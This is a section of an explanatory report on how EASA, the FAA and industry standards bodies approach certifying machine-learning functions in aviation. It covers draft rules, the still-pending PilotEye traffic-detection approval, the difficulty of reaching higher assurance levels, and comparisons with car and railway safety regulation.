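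## What regulators and standards require, and what has been approved

Aviation authorities accept that their established methods are not enough for learnt functions. They must decide what to require instead while researchers are still working on the alternatives. EASA and the FAA have both started with frozen models in tasks where a mistake would do limited harm, but they disagree about whether to write general rules before or after dealing with the first products.

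### General rules first or products first

EASA published general guidance before it had approved any machine-learning product. It issued a roadmap in 2020, then concept papers in 2021 and 2024 that set objectives for data, training and verification. The guidance centres on learning assurance, the planned activities meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in data and training. EASA's definition also requires the ML constituent to reach a specified level of performance and to generalise well enough.

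The FAA began a little later and builds its approach from individual applications. The applicant describes a particular function, and where existing rules do not fit, the FAA and the applicant agree in an "issue paper" on what evidence will be enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, under its 2024 roadmap, the agency keeps existing safety processes unless they are clearly inadequate. It favours narrow functions of low criticality at first, and treats experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as opportunities to gain experience.

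Collins Aerospace took this approach with a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot makes the decision, so the function needs only level D. Collins described the network, its ODD, the training data and the test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper on how such evidence can show compliance. This approval covers the method and does not certify a product that contains the network.

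Under EASA's approach, a manufacturer knows before it collects the first image what it will have to show, and every applicant faces the same demands. The risk is that EASA asks for something nobody knows how to provide. Its guidance calls for quantifiable bounds on generalisation, but the bounds that theorists derive from training data are far too loose for aviation's limits. It also calls for complete data, and the MLEAP project found no single method that can demonstrate completeness.

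The FAA tests each demand on a real product, but the lessons may not carry over to harder products. If a failure of the altitude function is minor, about 3,000 failure-free hours would support its failure-rate limit, so the first agreement avoided the hardest problem. The FAA's roadmap also expects applicants to show that an AI system's decisions trace to requirements. An altitude function can come close to this because engineers already have an algorithm to compare it with, but for the runway finder they have only the requirement to find the runway.

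In practice the two strategies overlap. EASA applies its general guidance case by case through a special condition for individual projects, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), and the FAA is helping to write an international standard.

### What the European proposals cover

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. EASA (2026) describes four levels:

- Level 0 systems process information without direct contact with the user and without a link to decisions.
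- Level 1 systems support people, for example by pointing something out to a pilot.
- Level 2 systems make decisions or take actions automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention at the time.

These levels are separate from the development assurance levels. A runway finder that only displays its result is Level 1, but a misleading display could still be hazardous.

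Three documents set out most of what applicants can expect, and none of them was final in autumn 2026.

| Document | Scope | Status in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Levels 1 and 2; no learning in service | Comments closed in March; EASA's responses outstanding in September |
| Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Comments closed on 12 August; still a proposal |
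| Joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 | Offline supervised learning, up to level C | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 |

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for comment that would bring the requirements of the European Union's AI Act for high-risk systems into aviation. A second proposal will connect the first draft's general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. It was planned for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), and AVweb still described it as a future step in September 2026.

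EASA summarised its requirements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Developers would have to define the operational domain and ensure that the training, validation and test data accurately represent it. They would also have to control the quality of the data and labels, trace the data to their sources and keep the data sets independent of each other. For the runway finder, the independence requirement should rule out a random split that puts neighbouring video frames in different data sets.

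Developers would complete training before the product enters service, and would control and document every later update. They would verify performance and robustness, handle inputs outside the intended domain, and define indicators that reveal any decline in performance during service. EASA's summary gives no minimum amount of data and no maximum error rate. Each applicant therefore has to argue how much data is enough and what error rate is acceptable, though a single figure for either would make little sense for functions as different as an altitude adviser and a runway finder.

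Proposed Issue 03, which EASA released in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Reinforcement learning relies on a numerical reward, so there may be no labelled examples to check, and assessors would have to examine the reward and the simulator instead. Symbolic AI is easier to trace because it draws conclusions from rules and facts that people can read. At Level 3, a remote or absent person may be unable to take over when the system fails.

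The agency also has a rule of thumb for AI tools that engineers use on the ground. A tool may not need its own approval, called qualification, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. It does need qualification if a safety-related activity relies on its output without that check. For example, a network that labels runway images would need qualification unless people or another independent method checked its labels.

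### The joint industry standard

ED-324 and ARP6983 are the European and American numbers for the same document. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, has worked on the subject since 2019. If the European and American authorities both accept the document, a manufacturer could follow one process for both, as it does with DO-178C.

The first issue covers aircraft and air traffic systems but not information security or human factors. SAE International and EUROCAE say the limit at level C is meant to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Excluding models that learn in service reduces the risk further.

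The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists the standard as a draft due at the end of December. The companion report of worked examples has slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, so the first users may have to interpret the standard without it.

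EASA worries that the document will come too late for its rulemaking. The FAA objects to the document's emphasis on the development process and wants more evidence about the finished model. The FAA's objection has merit because a new learning process has no service record.

### What has been approved

The product closest to approval appeared to be PilotEye, a camera system that helps pilots of small aircraft spot other traffic. Daedalean, a Swiss company, supplies the neural network, and the avionics manufacturer Avidyne supplies the conventional equipment. Avidyne applied in December 2021 for permission to install it in existing aircraft, according to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*. The FAA leads the approval process, and EASA validates it at the same time.

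The expected date of the first approval has moved several times. Warwick gave early 2025 in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*. By October 2024, Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, was speaking of a first Level 1 certification in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). He later said that EASA might certify a traffic detection system early in 2026 (CAPA, *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*). No approval appears to have been announced by autumn 2026.

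PilotEye's developers are aiming for level C for both PilotEye and Ailumina Vista, the helicopter version (AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) describes both). PilotEye can detect a Cessna 172, a common light aircraft, at two miles and a small drone at a few hundred yards, according to Aerospace Testing International. Two light aircraft flying straight towards each other at 120 knots each would collide about 26 seconds after being two miles apart. At the same speed, an aircraft would reach a hovering drone 300 yards ahead in about four seconds. The first version uses ordinary cameras, and Avidyne may add infrared or radar later.

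Avidyne has flown hundreds of hours of tests. Showing that the system meets the level C limit for an airliner would take 300,000 hours without a failure. Small aircraft have easier limits, but even a limit of 10⁻⁴ per hour would take 30,000 hours. The case for approval therefore has to rest mainly on how Daedalean collected the data and trained the network, and on the pilot, who still has to look outside. If the system misses an aircraft, an attentive pilot is no worse off than without it. The danger is greater if pilots come to rely on the system and look out less, which is a human-factors question.

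In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected another product to be approved first, a system that warns crews when they are about to overrun the runway. That approval does not seem to have been announced either. In late 2025, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation, and nothing in the public record since then contradicts this.

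Demonstrations are much easier to find than approvals. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system similar to the runway finder, but it was a research report for the FAA, not an application for approval. In September 2026, EASA chose ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition for AI systems, but being chosen does not give permission to install a system. One of the finalists helps crews compare their options in flight.

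### Why levels A and B are harder

Developers can fit machine learning into existing processes up to level C, according to a study of a runway-sign classifier. Christensen and colleagues cite the study as a demonstration of this for selected applications, and add that standard verification methods are not enough at higher levels.

DO-178C is part of the explanation. At level D, developers test the software against its high-level requirements but need not verify the code against low-level requirements or measure structural coverage. A learnt function can therefore avoid several of the requirements it is least able to meet. Level C adds low-level requirements, traceable code and statement coverage. The runway-sign team handled the step up to level C with an architecture of two dissimilar networks, since aviation practice allows two independent parts developed to a lower level to support a function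 at a higher one.

Using two networks helps only up to a point. Suppose each network gives the crew misleading information once in 1,000 hours, a rate that a team can support with 3,000 failure-free hours of testing. By the earlier formula for two channels, the pair meets the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure if the correlation between their failures is below about 0.009. For a hazardous failure, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and even independent networks would fail ten times too often. If the team made each network ten times better and tested it for ten times as long, the correlation would have to be below 0.0009 to meet that limit. Nobody has a practical way to show that two networks trained for the same task are that independent.

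EASA will at first accept only ML constituents that contain no items at level A or B. It also will not lower a network's level merely because the network is part of a larger system. That seems to leave room for the runway finder, because its satellite comparison is a separate, conventional check, but the applicant would have to justify the lower level before training begins.

### Cars: the manufacturer's argument

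Carmakers face less scrutiny before they sell a car. In Europe, an authority approves each type of vehicle based on tests and on audits of the manufacturer's documents. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and no agency approves the design beforehand. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless services.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. It offers little help when a car brakes hard because its camera system mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle, even though every component worked as designed. ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality, covers such cases. It therefore fits the errors that remain in a correctly trained network much better than ISO 26262 does.

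ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting the system's use, and search for unknown ones through simulation and road tests. They also set a limit on the risk that may remain. If a carmaker allows dangerous false braking at most once per 10 million kilometres, 30 million kilometres without an occurrence would support that figure at 95 per cent confidence, as long as the test roads resemble the roads customers use.

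ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both standards to AI and adds guidance on data sets, training and the safety argument. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Manufacturers still choose their own targets and must defend them. This lets them bring a learnt function to market sooner than an aircraft maker could, but leaves more doubt to resolve through investigations and recalls once the function is on public roads.

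### Railways: comparison with an accepted system

European railways are regulated more like aviation. The EU Agency for Railways or a national authority authorises a vehicle after an independent assessment. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, still emphasises written requirements.

European law gives the applicant three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. No established code covers learnt obstacle detection, and the limits of testing make an explicit estimate difficult. Comparison looks more promising, because the existing system is a driver watching the track. But the applicant would need to know how reliably drivers notice obstacles such as a fallen tree at dusk, and railways have had little reason to measure that.

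Railways can often avoid certifying machine learning. Driverless metros have run for decades without learnt perception because fences and platform doors keep people off the track, and signalling keeps trains apart. Driverless operation is harder on open lines. A train at 160 kilometres an hour that slows by 0.7 metres per second every second needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop, so a camera would have to recognise a person at that distance. The German research project safe.trAIn, which ran from 2022 to 2024, worked on a safety argument for AI in driverless regional trains, but an operator would still need authorisation for a particular train.

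### Too slow, or too lenient?

Manufacturers have reason to complain about the pace. The joint committee has worked for seven years without publishing its main standard, and PilotEye's application is nearly five years old. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the FAA and EASA do not agree on a process, companies will have to do the same work twice, which could make useful safety functions too expensive to develop. Delay also reduces safety if a traffic detector would have prevented collisions in the meantime.

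It is hard to say how much of the delay the rules have caused, because outsiders can't see whether an application is waiting for the authority or for better evidence, and companies' priorities change. Destinus, a group with defence and civil business, bought Daedalean in December 2025. According to ASDNews' *Destinus completes acquisition Daedalean accelerating nextgen AI defense civil aviation* (2025), civil work will continue while the purchase speeds up defence applications. An earlier standard would not have solved the technical problems. For a function like the runway finder, it would still have had to exclude levels A and B or accept evidence that cannot support them.

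The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use and that authorities should certify AI to the same standards as everything else on board. It also warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. EASA replies that it limits how critical AI functions can be, forbids learning in service and requires explanations that users can understand. It expects extra safety measures when a model can't be fully understood.

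A ban on every model that people cannot read would exclude the collision-avoidance networks that engineers have checked at each grid point, although the evidence for these is better than for much conventional software. The association's call for equal standards is better justified. If a network receives level C because its developers completed all the prescribed activities, the authority is assuming, as it does for ordinary code, that those activities are sufficient, but without decades of service records to support the assumption. Operators will have to build such a record with the first approved networks, by reporting wrong outputs that the crew noticed in time as well as those that led to an incident.
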